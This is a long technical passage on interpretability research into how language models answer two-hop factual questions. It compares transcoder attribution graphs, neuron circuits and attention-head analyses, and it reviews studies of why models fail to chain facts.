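The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, with the predicted direction getting gradually worse. The predicted size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors frozen after a disturbance, while the original model recalculates them. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their error was smaller one layer after the disturbance but grew slightly faster after that.

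Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers ahead and much worse many layers ahead. Analyzing a two-hop question requires both kinds of prediction. The step from "Dallas" to Texas may take only a few layers, which would make that edge relatively trustworthy. The effect of "Dallas" on the final answer builds up over most of the model, so the graph predicts its size poorly. This is another reason to measure the mediated share by intervening on the original model instead of estimating it from the graph.

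Larger transcoders might not solve the problem. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLP layers in the 18-layer model, and found that the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. One inherent limitation is that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer can respond to many more.

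One proposed alternative to transcoders replaces each MLP with a set of linear transforms, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, whereas a transform multiplies the whole residual stream vector by a matrix, so its output depends on its input. In principle, a single "capital of" transform could turn Texas into Austin and California into Sacramento, which would be much closer to a lookup than having a separate feature for every capital. The transforms matched the original MLPs' Jacobians substantially better than transcoders did, but they didn't always represent general relations. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform specific to France.

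### What the features can miss

Even if every edge in a graph is right, the bridge may be missing from its feature nodes. The most obvious place it could be is an error node. Ameisen and colleagues note that their transcoders aren't large enough to have a feature for every concept a model might represent. Texas is common enough to get its own features, but a minor province or an obscure film director may not be. The multi-laboratory review found that error nodes are often so prevalent that researchers can't trace the important circuits at all.

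The local replacement model is also less reliable after an intervention because it keeps error nodes fixed. If an error node contains information about Dallas, it will still supply that information after a swap to California, though the original model might not.

Error also varies within a model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to an image generator, and their normalised error ranged from 0.001 for some that process the text prompt to 0.30 for some that process the image. A low average error can therefore hide a high error in one layer, and for a two-hop question, that layer might be the one that computes the bridge.

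Another problem is feature splitting, where a transcoder represents one concept with many narrow features. A model might have a single Texas direction, while its transcoder has separate features for Texas in addresses, football reports and geography questions. Ameisen and colleagues found that features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand helps, but it makes results harder to compare across prompts, because each prompt may activate a different subset of the Texas features. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a worse case, where splitting prevented the method from finding the direction the model was computing with.

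Splitting can lead to feature absorption, where a narrow feature takes over cases that should belong to a broader one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. In the Dallas question, a "Dallas" feature could absorb the information that Dallas is in Texas. The general Texas features would then stay inactive, and the graph would show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin", just as it would for a memorised link, even if the model had represented Texas and used it. A per-layer transcoder could produce this error as easily as a CLT.

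Inactive features can also matter when the model has switched them off. Some models answer a two-hop question with the bridge entity, so a model that answers correctly may have to suppress the bridge entity "Texas" as an output. Features involved in that suppression could be missing from the graph if the model has switched them off. Comparing partner prompts will reveal some of them. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were deleted.

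Finally, transcoders can break up structure that spans many inputs. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate lookup features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These features may predict the right output for each sum, but they miss the general method. A graph of the Dallas prompt may likewise show how a model got from Texas to Austin without showing whether it has a general way of looking up capitals.

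### Features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which transcoder features correspond to something in the original model. They examined 13 open per-layer transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many features were near-copies of single MLP neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In late layers, these "neuron features" made up around half of all active features, and more in the larger Gemma models.

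The remaining features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, with a million features each time, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. Nearly half of those were neuron features. The non-neuron features also contributed little to the transcoder's match with the original layer's Jacobian. In one layer of Gemma 3 (4B), similarity to the true Jacobian was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the rest.

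The other features can still be meaningful. In a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red", three neurons respond to the word, but each also responds to other things, such as transparency or words that sound like "ted". Some transcoder features combined these neurons into a much cleaner signal for "red". It is unclear whether the model itself uses that signal or the transcoder only assembled it from the neurons.

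An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 (8B) shows how hard it is to tell whether a feature reflects the model or the tool. One transcoder had 87 features that wrote to the directions the model uses for sums, and 63 of them were closely aligned with neurons. Removing those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, much further than the separate results would suggest, so the 24 features may overlap with something the model uses as a backup.

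For a two-hop question, the late features that promote "Austin" are the most likely to match neurons. The bridge, Texas, often appears earlier, where features that match neurons make up a third or less of the nodes in most graphs. The early features might be unreliable, or early neurons might mix more concepts together, in which case a transcoder would be more useful there. If two transcoders trained from different starting points both place Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", the step is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

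### Practical checks

A researcher who has both kinds of transcoder for a model can begin by comparing their graphs:

| Main path in the per-layer graph | Main path in the cross-layer graph | Likely explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Texas | Through Texas | The model uses Texas | Measure how much of the answer depends on it |
| Through Texas | Directly to "Austin" | The CLT skipped a step, or the per-layer transcoder invented one | Swap Texas using a direction from another method |
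| Directly to "Austin" | Through Texas | Errors or a missing feature broke the per-layer chain | Look at error nodes in the middle layers |
| Directly to "Austin" | Directly to "Austin" | A memorised link, or both transcoders missed Texas | Look for Texas with a probe or the J-lens |

Testing a suspicious direct edge takes a more careful intervention than inhibiting the feature it starts from. Suppose layer 8 of a model writes "Texas" and layer 15 uses it to write "Austin", but a CLT has learned a "Dallas" feature that writes both. Inhibiting that feature in every layer up to 15 directly subtracts "Austin" from layer 15's output, so the answer changes and the false edge appears to be confirmed.

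A better test inhibits the feature only up to layer 8, restores the Texas representation, and lets the later layers recompute. If the model still answers "Austin", the direct edge probably came from the transcoder. If the probability of "Austin" falls sharply even with the Texas representation restored, the model must be using something else about Dallas. The direction used to restore Texas should come from a probe or the J-lens, since a direction from the same transcoder could have the same errors.

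Measuring an intervention's effect at several depths, not only at the output, also helps locate errors in the graph. If the graph correctly predicts how the Texas features respond but not how the "say Austin" features do, the missing or mistaken step is probably between them. Running the intervention over several ranges of layers and publishing all the results shows whether the conclusion depends on a favourable choice of range.

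Unusual inputs can expose features that the transcoder has memorised. A researcher could replace Dallas with a small Texan town, reword the question, or translate it. If the direct edge appears only for Dallas in its most familiar wording, either the model or the transcoder has memorised that case. Testing the direct route in the original model, with its representation of Texas held fixed, can show which one.

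Reports should give the error nodes' share of the influence alongside any other share calculated from a graph. For example, if 50% of the influence on "Austin" passes through Texas, 20% bypasses it and 30% originates in error nodes, the share through Texas could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the error influence belongs to that route, to 80%, if all of it does. Reporting this range is more honest than dividing 50 by 70 to get 71%, which assumes that the error influence splits between the two routes in the same proportion as the rest.

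## Repeating the test with neurons and attention heads

Researchers train a transcoder after the model is finished, so a Texas feature in an attribution graph could be a product of the transcoder's training. Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model itself. If a test on them also finds a step from Dallas to Texas, transcoder error can't explain that result.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things and an attention head can copy many kinds of information, so a bridge entity spread over many of them may be hard to recognise. A transcoder can add a step that the model doesn't take, whereas neurons are more likely to obscure a real one. Because their typical errors differ, agreement between neurons and transcoder features is better evidence than agreement between two similar transcoders.

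### Scoring neurons

Most researchers avoided tracing circuits through neurons because they expected to need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that the problem came partly from where they measured and partly from how they calculated importance.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output vector, whose individual entries have no special meaning. The researchers instead used the activations of the neurons inside the MLP. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes useful quantities more likely to align with single neurons. They tested both on a grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents are"). Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

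To calculate importance, they used a method called RelP, which freezes attention weights and normalisation factors just as an attribution graph does. It also has to deal with the neurons' own nonlinearity. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two linear readings of the residual stream, g and u:

h = g · σ(g) · u,

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. RelP fixes σ(g) at its value on the prompt, s, which leaves h = s · g · u. A neuron's score is then its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output m that the researcher wants to explain:

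score = h · ∂m/∂h.

RelP halves the gradient at each product of g and u, because otherwise every pass through an MLP would double the apparent contribution of whatever came before it. For example, if s = 1 and g = u = 3, then h = 9, but multiplying g and u by their gradients gives 3 × 3 for each, or 18 in total. With the gradient halved, the scores add up correctly from layer to layer, and one backward pass is enough to compute them.

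With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the grammar task, which makes it about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The comparison didn't include transcoders, though. A two-hop circuit may also need more neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" is simpler than chaining two facts.

### The neurons behind "Austin"

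In the same study, the researchers traced 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They defined m as the sum of the five highest logits and kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions.

This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups:

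| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | The word "capital"; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | Words ending in "un" |

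The groups match those in the original Dallas graph, although the model and the units are different. The match is less surprising because the researchers knew which groups to look for and set aside 234 other neurons. The order of the layers fits a two-step computation, but the first two steps are not clearly separate. Both "Dallas" neurons respond to other places in Texas, so the model may begin to represent the state as soon as it reads the city.

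The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change Llama's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, as suppressing the "Dallas" features had done in Haiku. As with Haiku, the researchers could choose the factor for each group.

A more constrained test covered all 50 questions. It used only the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, never reversing its sign. In most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. For Dallas, that would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

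This shows that the model often has the bridge entity available when it answers, but not that the answer depends on it. A model that had memorised "Austin" might still output "Texas" when the names of capitals are suppressed. Replacing the Texas neurons' activations with those from the Oakland question would test this dependence more directly.

A follow-up by the same team, *ADAG*, relies less on human judgement. For each neuron, it calculates how much of the activation comes from each word of the prompt and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate answer. It then groups neurons with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group. It scores each description by how well a second model can use it to predict the group's behaviour. For a Texas group, the predictions had a correlation of 0.871 with the true contributions of the input words and 0.997 with the true effects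 on the answers. Descriptions of a "say Austin" group did worse, at 0.437 and 0.598. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

### When neurons miss the bridge

Patel and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 2 (2B), using the same 100 questions about capitals and the same automated labelling system for both. The system assigned 60.2% of the transcoder features to a supernode but only 21.6% of the neurons, which suggests that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. They had to start with roughly three times as many neurons as features to end up with a similar number of grouped units, about 30 per graph.

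For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the transcoder graph had a Vermont supernode, but the neuron graph did not. For a question about Wilmington, Delaware, the transcoder graph had supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey alongside the bridge, and the neuron graph lacked those two.

The most likely reason no neuron was labeled Vermont is that Gemma represents Vermont across many neurons, none of which responds to it clearly enough on its own. Some of these neurons may also have fallen below the cutoff of 150 neurons per graph. Alternatively, the transcoder may have assembled a Vermont signal that Gemma never uses. To test whether Gemma uses it, a researcher could take the neurons whose combined output best matches the Vermont feature and set them all to the values they take on a question about another state. If the answer changes to that state's capital, Gemma uses the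 step even though no single neuron represents it.

### What frozen attention hides

Neuron graphs, like transcoder graphs, freeze attention weights, so neither kind shows why each head attended to the position it did, even when the two agree completely.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not that it chose the name because "Aunt" came before it. The graph could look the same if the model had just copied the most recent name.

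The Dallas prompt mentions only one city, but a prompt such as "Ann lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Oakland. The capital of Bob's state is" requires the model to choose between two. A graph might correctly show Oakland leading to California and then to Sacramento, but not how the model picked Oakland over Dallas. That choice is an extra hop, and it happens in the attention weights.

The bridge can also affect the answer by changing where a head reads. In an invented example, a head has an attention weight of 0.5 on the position of "Dallas", which holds 4 units of "Austin", so the head passes on 2. Removing the bridge, Texas, halves both the weight and the content, so the head passes on 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a loss of 1.5. If the weight is frozen at 0.5, the head still passes on 1, so the measured loss is only 1, which understates the role of Texas by a third.

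### Explaining where a head reads

Kamath and colleagues developed a way to trace the attention weights themselves. A head's weight on a position depends on a score that it calculates from two residual stream vectors, one at the position doing the reading (the query) and one at the position it might read from (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

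score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors.

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are those of a feature at the key position, and W_QK is a matrix built from the head's weights. The researcher can rank these terms, called QK attributions, from largest to smallest.

For the "Aunt" prompt, the list suggested that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of the attention scores. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, probably because later heads otherwise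 compensate. A test that disables a few heads can therefore miss a step for the same reason as one that disables a few layers.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is impractical in a transcoder graph because information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer instead, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and the resulting graph may describe only the exact prompt it was built for.

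Their two factual examples are more about choosing and checking answers than recalling them. In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the heads read from option B because "correct answer" features were active on "1945". But error nodes hid most of how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is the step someone studying recall would want to see.

The other example asks whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the attention calculation changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

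One reason to avoid yes-or-no questions when testing two-hop recall is that a model asked whether Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas might only check that the two cities are associated, without identifying Texas. Asking it to complete the sentence at least requires it to produce the capital.

Another approach replaces the attention layers with something easier to interpret, as a transcoder does for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces *low-rank sparse attention*, or Lorsa, which is trained to predict an attention layer's outputs from its inputs. Lorsa uses many simple heads that each write in a single direction, and only a few of them are active at any position.

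The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders so that a graph can include both attention and MLP nodes. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting an attention node shows which pairs of features contributed most to where it attends. Lin and colleagues give an example graph for the Dallas prompt in Qwen3 (1.7B), but report no interventions on it. Lorsa also carries the same risk as a transcoder. Its heads don't just copy the original heads' rules for where to attend, so the computation that leads them to attend to "Dallas" may differ from the model's.

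### Bridge Routing Heads

Researchers can also look for important heads without building a graph. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that carry an already identified bridge entity into the final answer. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and couldn't guess the answer from a shortened prompt in any of the five languages.

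The search had three stages. The first used gradients to estimate each head's importance on three kinds of question. For Stephen Harper, these ask for his country (first hop), the capital of his country (two-hop) and the capital of Canada (second hop). After putting the three measures on a common scale, Kim and colleagues combined them:

score = importance on first hop + importance on two-hop − importance on second hop.

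A high score means a head matters more when the model has to find the bridge than when the question supplies it. The researchers chose heads that ranked near the top in all five languages as candidates for a general set. They then excluded these heads and took the top 4% of the rest in each language other than English as candidates for language-specific sets.

In the second stage, they replaced each candidate head's output with its average over many prompts and kept the head only if this made the correct answer less likely. In the third, they used Patchscopes to check whether the model could name the bridge from the activations at the head's layer. They ran this check only on the language-specific candidates.

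The table shows the final sets and the effect of replacing all of a set's outputs with their averages. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so an increase of 0.7 roughly halves that probability.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| General heads | 70 | 42 |
| Korean / Chinese / Japanese / Spanish heads | 8 / 11 / 31 / 9 | 87 / 38 / 28 / 31 |
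| Increase in loss without the general heads | 1.68–2.07 | 0.84–1.15 |
| Increase in loss without one language's heads | 0.08–0.33 | 0.50–0.93 |
| Largest increase without equally many random heads | 0.053 | 0.021 |

Removing the general heads had 39 to 89 times the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. In Llama, removing the general heads typically cut the probability of the right answer to between an eighth and a fifth of its original value.

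Kim and colleagues also doubled the general heads' output on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37–52% of the errors in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, depending on the language, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. But accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly fell to 89.5% in Llama and 87.3% in Qwen.

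These heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge is weaker. The general heads, which have the largest effects in both models, were not tested with Patchscopes. For the other heads, the Patchscopes check examined the whole layer's activations, so it can't show that the bridge passed through a particular head. The check was also lenient, since a head passed if the bridge was named once in several attempts. When Kim and colleagues required at least three successes, the number of Korean heads in Llama fell from 8 to 1, Japanese heads from 31 to 13, and Chinese and Spanish heads to zero. In Qwen, 49 of the 87 Korean heads remained.

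The scoring formula also doesn't establish that the general heads only carry the bridge. Ranking heads by their importance on two-hop questions alone gave nearly the same order as the full formula (a rank correlation of 0.962), though the full formula produced a smaller set of candidates. Some of the general heads may therefore help answer questions of any kind. Removing them while the model answers "What is the capital of Canada?" would help test this, because a head that only carries the bridge shouldn't be needed when the question already names it.

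The sets of language-specific heads barely overlap between languages, with an average similarity of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen, where 1 means identical. Some separation was inevitable because Kim and colleagues had already removed the heads that ranked highly in every language, which form the general set. The general set is the more useful finding for two-hop recall, since it suggests that part of the route doesn't depend on how a particular language phrases the question. Kim and colleagues had kept the subject's name in English throughout, but when they translated it, about 70% of the general candidates reappeared.

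### When the units disagree

A disagreement between units is informative only if the model and the question are the same. If Texas appears among Haiku's features but not among another model's neurons, the two models may work differently.

If the bridge appears among a model's transcoder features but not among its neurons, that is weak evidence against the step, because neurons often lack clear labels. The neurons deserve more weight when the bridge appears among them but not among the features. If neurons that respond to Texas also control the answer in the expected way, they are part of the model's computation even without a matching feature, and the transcoder has probably missed or absorbed the concept.

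Attention heads can seem to contradict the graph when it shows Texas but no head carries Texas to the end of the prompt. The model may be doing both hops at "Dallas", in which case the heads would carry "Austin" instead. To check, a researcher could run the Dallas question, replace the outputs of the heads that read from "Dallas" with the corresponding outputs from the Oakland question, and see what those heads bring to the last position. If they bring "California", the second lookup probably happens at the last position. If they bring "Sacramento", the model did the lookup earlier, and Texas could still be a faithful step.

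If removing certain heads ruins the answer but neither neurons nor features show a bridge entity, the researcher knows that the heads contribute to the answer but not what information they carry. It could be the name of the city, the state or the capital, so this result is not evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Such evidence would require a narrower swap that changes only the state.

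## How often models pass through the intermediate step, and why they fail

The Dallas swaps don't show how often models answer two-hop questions through the bridge entity, or why they so often fail to combine two facts they can recall separately. To study these questions, researchers have compared activations across hundreds of right and wrong answers. They have also trained models on invented facts, so they know exactly which facts each model was trained on.

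### Reading the bridge across many questions

In 2024, Biran and colleagues compared six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected one group of questions it answered correctly and another it got wrong even though it could recall both facts. Each group had 172 to 656 questions.

They read the activations with Patchscopes, using a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in "x". For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they replaced the activation at "x" with the one at "Imagine" and checked whether the model then named John Lennon, the bridge entity. They generated three continuations per insertion and counted it as a success if at least one named the bridge entity.

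When a model answered correctly, the bridge was readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. The final answer was readable at the last token in 71–86% of cases. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 on average and the answer between layers 13 and 14.

Patchscopes can miss a bridge that the model uses and find one that the model ignores, so the 46–75% doesn't estimate how often the models reasoned in two steps. The bridge was also readable in 41–78% of the questions the models got wrong, so its presence is a poor guide to whether a model will answer correctly. Swaps test more directly whether a model uses the bridge, and their success rates in the Claude models (54–70%) are probably closer to a minimum for how often it does.

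### Hopping too late

Biran and colleagues proposed that models often fail because they start the second hop too late. A model that has identified John Lennon can look up his spouse only in the remaining layers, and those layers may not store the fact. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in failures than in successes, which gives this explanation some support. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the average was layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes. In Llama 2 13B and the smaller Pythia model, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

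Their main test was back-patching. They recorded an activation from a later layer, reran the same prompt, and inserted the activation into an earlier layer at the same position. This lets the model process its own partial result with layers it has already used once. The table shows how many of the failed questions this corrected:

| Model | Back-patching at the end of the first hop | Back-patching at the last token |
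|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs and the 80-layer Llama 3 70B has more than 3,000, so some successes may come from the number of attempts. Trying the same number of insertions from an unrelated question would show how many successes arise this way. Random disturbance would probably rarely produce a specific name like "Yoko Ono", but it could help a model that had almost given that answer.

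At the last token, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, as the hypothesis predicts. At the end of the first hop, it worked best when the activation came from a fairly low layer. That seems more like giving the model a second attempt at finding the bridge entity than correcting a second hop that happened too late.

### When the bridge beats the answer

The wrong answers a model gives can also help explain why it fails. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, gave Llama 2 7B 568 prompts about people, such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model gave the right answer (Leopold) in 52.3% of cases, the bridge (Maria, the mother) in 42.4%, and the person's own spouse (Constanze) in 5.3%.

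Yu and colleagues explain this by noting that at the word "mother" the model has read only "Mozart's mother", so the upper layers at that position prepare to output "Maria". In the failures, the last position picks up this information around layer 28, which leaves only a few layers to look up Maria's husband. Those layers do begin the second lookup and make "Leopold" more likely, but the copied information makes the bridge, "Maria", more likely still. They say this partly agrees with the idea of hopping too late.

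Their remedy, back attention, resembles a trained version of back-patching. It adds an attention layer that lets an early layer, on a second pass, use activations that later layers produced on the first. On two-hop questions, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 11.5% to 47.8% and Qwen2.5 14B's from 3.9% to 34.6%. The original models got no extra training, so part of the gain may come from the training itself. A fairer comparison used small models trained from scratch on addition. A one-layer model scored 83.8%, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%.

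### When the answer is readable before the bridge

Liu and colleagues found that the final answer often becomes readable in an earlier layer than the bridge, which they call layer-order inversion. We might expect the opposite order if the model worked through the chain one hop at a time. Among Llama 3 8B's correct answers where both the first bridge and the final answer were readable, inversion occurred in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The averages for two-hop questions hide these inversions, because the bridge becomes readable before the answer on average.

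The effect differs between models. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions first appeared at the last token between layers 9 and 10 on average, after the first bridge entity had appeared at the subject between layers 5 and 6. But that average comes from at most 42 questions.

In their recall-and-extract account, early layers recall facts from several hops at once. This recall can build up from layer to layer at one token, or from token to token as the wording makes some answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes, roughly

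P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + P(direct) × P(answer | direct) + other routes,

where pᵢ is the probability of completing hop i. If every hop succeeds with probability 0.8 (an invented figure), the product is 0.64 for two hops and 0.41 for four. The direct route has no such product, so it can matter more as chains get longer.

To test the account, Liu and colleagues ran the model with noise added to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from that run into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had larger effects than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. They interpret this as an "intuition-like signal" that biases the final choice. In Llama 3 8B, activations at the last tokens had much smaller effects than those at the subject.

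This weakens the case against serial reasoning. On average, the inversion is clearest in Llama 3, where the early activations at the last tokens have little effect on the answer. In GPT-J they do affect the answer, but the noise damages all the information those tokens have received about the subject, including any trace of the bridge entity.

An answer that is readable early may also be only a first guess, or it may be there by chance. Liu and colleagues point out that Patchscopes often produces common countries and cities when it reads early layers, and some of these will match the target entity. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the answer's average lead over the first bridge in Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the filter.

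Disproving serial use requires intervening on the bridge. If a researcher replaced the bridge wherever the model represents it, using a method that reliably works on one-hop questions, and the answer stayed the same, the model wasn't using the bridge. The reverse test is to erase the early trace of the answer and leave the bridge intact. If the model still answered correctly, it didn't need the trace. A related test in Claude compared swapping the bridge with swapping the answer at different depths, and the result favoured serial use.

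### Testing the country with city-to-capital examples

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* tested whether a model uses the bridge by taking the bridge from a prompt that asks for something else. Its prompts never state the relations, so after "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai,", the model has to infer from the examples that it should answer "Beijing".

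The researchers used Gemma 2 (27B) and facts about more than 40 countries. One prompt might pair cities with their countries' capitals and end with "Birmingham", while another pairs universities with their countries' telephone codes and ends with "EPFL", a Swiss university. They copied the last-token output of selected attention heads from the telephone-code prompt into the capital prompt. If that output encodes the country, the model should now answer the capital prompt with "Bern", which is not the correct answer to either original prompt.

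Two neighbouring heads in layer 24 had by far the strongest effect. In one experiment, changing only their output moved the expected capital into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and made it the top answer more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, the expected capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The copied activations came from a prompt that asked for a telephone code, so the researchers probably weren't just inserting a capital. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the country. It doesn't show that the model then looks up the capital, because the parallel-constraints account also predicts "Bern".

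The effect was strong after 20 examples but weak after two. Even after two, the heads distinguished between countries to some extent, so they were representing the bridge before it had much influence on the answer. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a weaker, noisier form of the same mechanism and was much less accurate.

### Training on facts that never appear together

*Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented two-fact chains. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included both facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The experiment used 30 wordings of each question.

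All four models answered the 243 unseen two-hop questions fairly well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, and in the two open models the right answer was not noticeably more probable than a random answer from the test set.

The researchers then tried two fixes on Llama 3 8B. The first trained layers 0–12 on the first facts and layers 12–24 on the second facts, so that the model stored them in a usable order. Accuracy stayed near chance. If order were the only problem and models normally stored facts at random depths, about half the questions should have worked even without this fix. The second fix rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do so for the questions in its training data, but not for new ones.

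The models did have some success when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt supplied both facts among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weak evidence of two-step reasoning because the researchers note that a model can link "Russ" and "Showing" directly when the names appear together.

The third exception used one invented fact and one real one, as in the question about the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. Across 17 such datasets, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It could have been expected to answer at most about 65% by chaining facts, so it reached nearly a third of that limit. It had no direct link to rely on.

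The researchers suggest that models struggle because the bridge entity has two roles. From "Russ's spouse is Hay", the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, while from "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing requires its internal representations of "Hay" in these two roles to match. Written reasoning avoids the problem because once the model writes "Hay", the word becomes an input. This explanation doesn't show why one real fact is enough to make composition possible, and the researchers leave that question open.

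### The identity bridge

Lin and colleagues tested this mismatch in small models trained from scratch. Their GPT-2-style model learned first-hop facts from a to b and second-hop facts from b to c. They took the model's activation from when it had worked out b, inserted it where the word b would normally go in a second-hop prompt, and found that the model couldn't give c. They then added training examples in which the model only had to repeat b. With this "identity bridge", the model could answer two-hop questions almost perfectly, although the training data still contained none. When they kept only a fraction of the repetition examples, accuracy fell roughly in proportion.

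However, the models may not have been reasoning in two steps. A much simpler model, with one layer and no selective attention, also succeeded. It scores each possible output y by adding up one number for each word in the question:

score(y) = W[a, y] + W[r₁, y] + W[r₂, y].

It has no step at which it could find b and then use b to look up c, so it can give the right answer only if a itself raises the score of c.

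For the simplest version of the task, Lin and colleagues proved that this model succeeds with the identity bridge if there are enough entities, and fails without it. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which different words share the same patterns of scores. The repetition examples and second-hop facts train the model to raise the scores of both b and c when given b. The first-hop facts train it to raise the score of b when given a. The simplest solution reuses b's pattern for a, which also raises the score of c. Without the repetition examples, the model isn't trained to raise b's score when given b, so a and b have no pattern to share.

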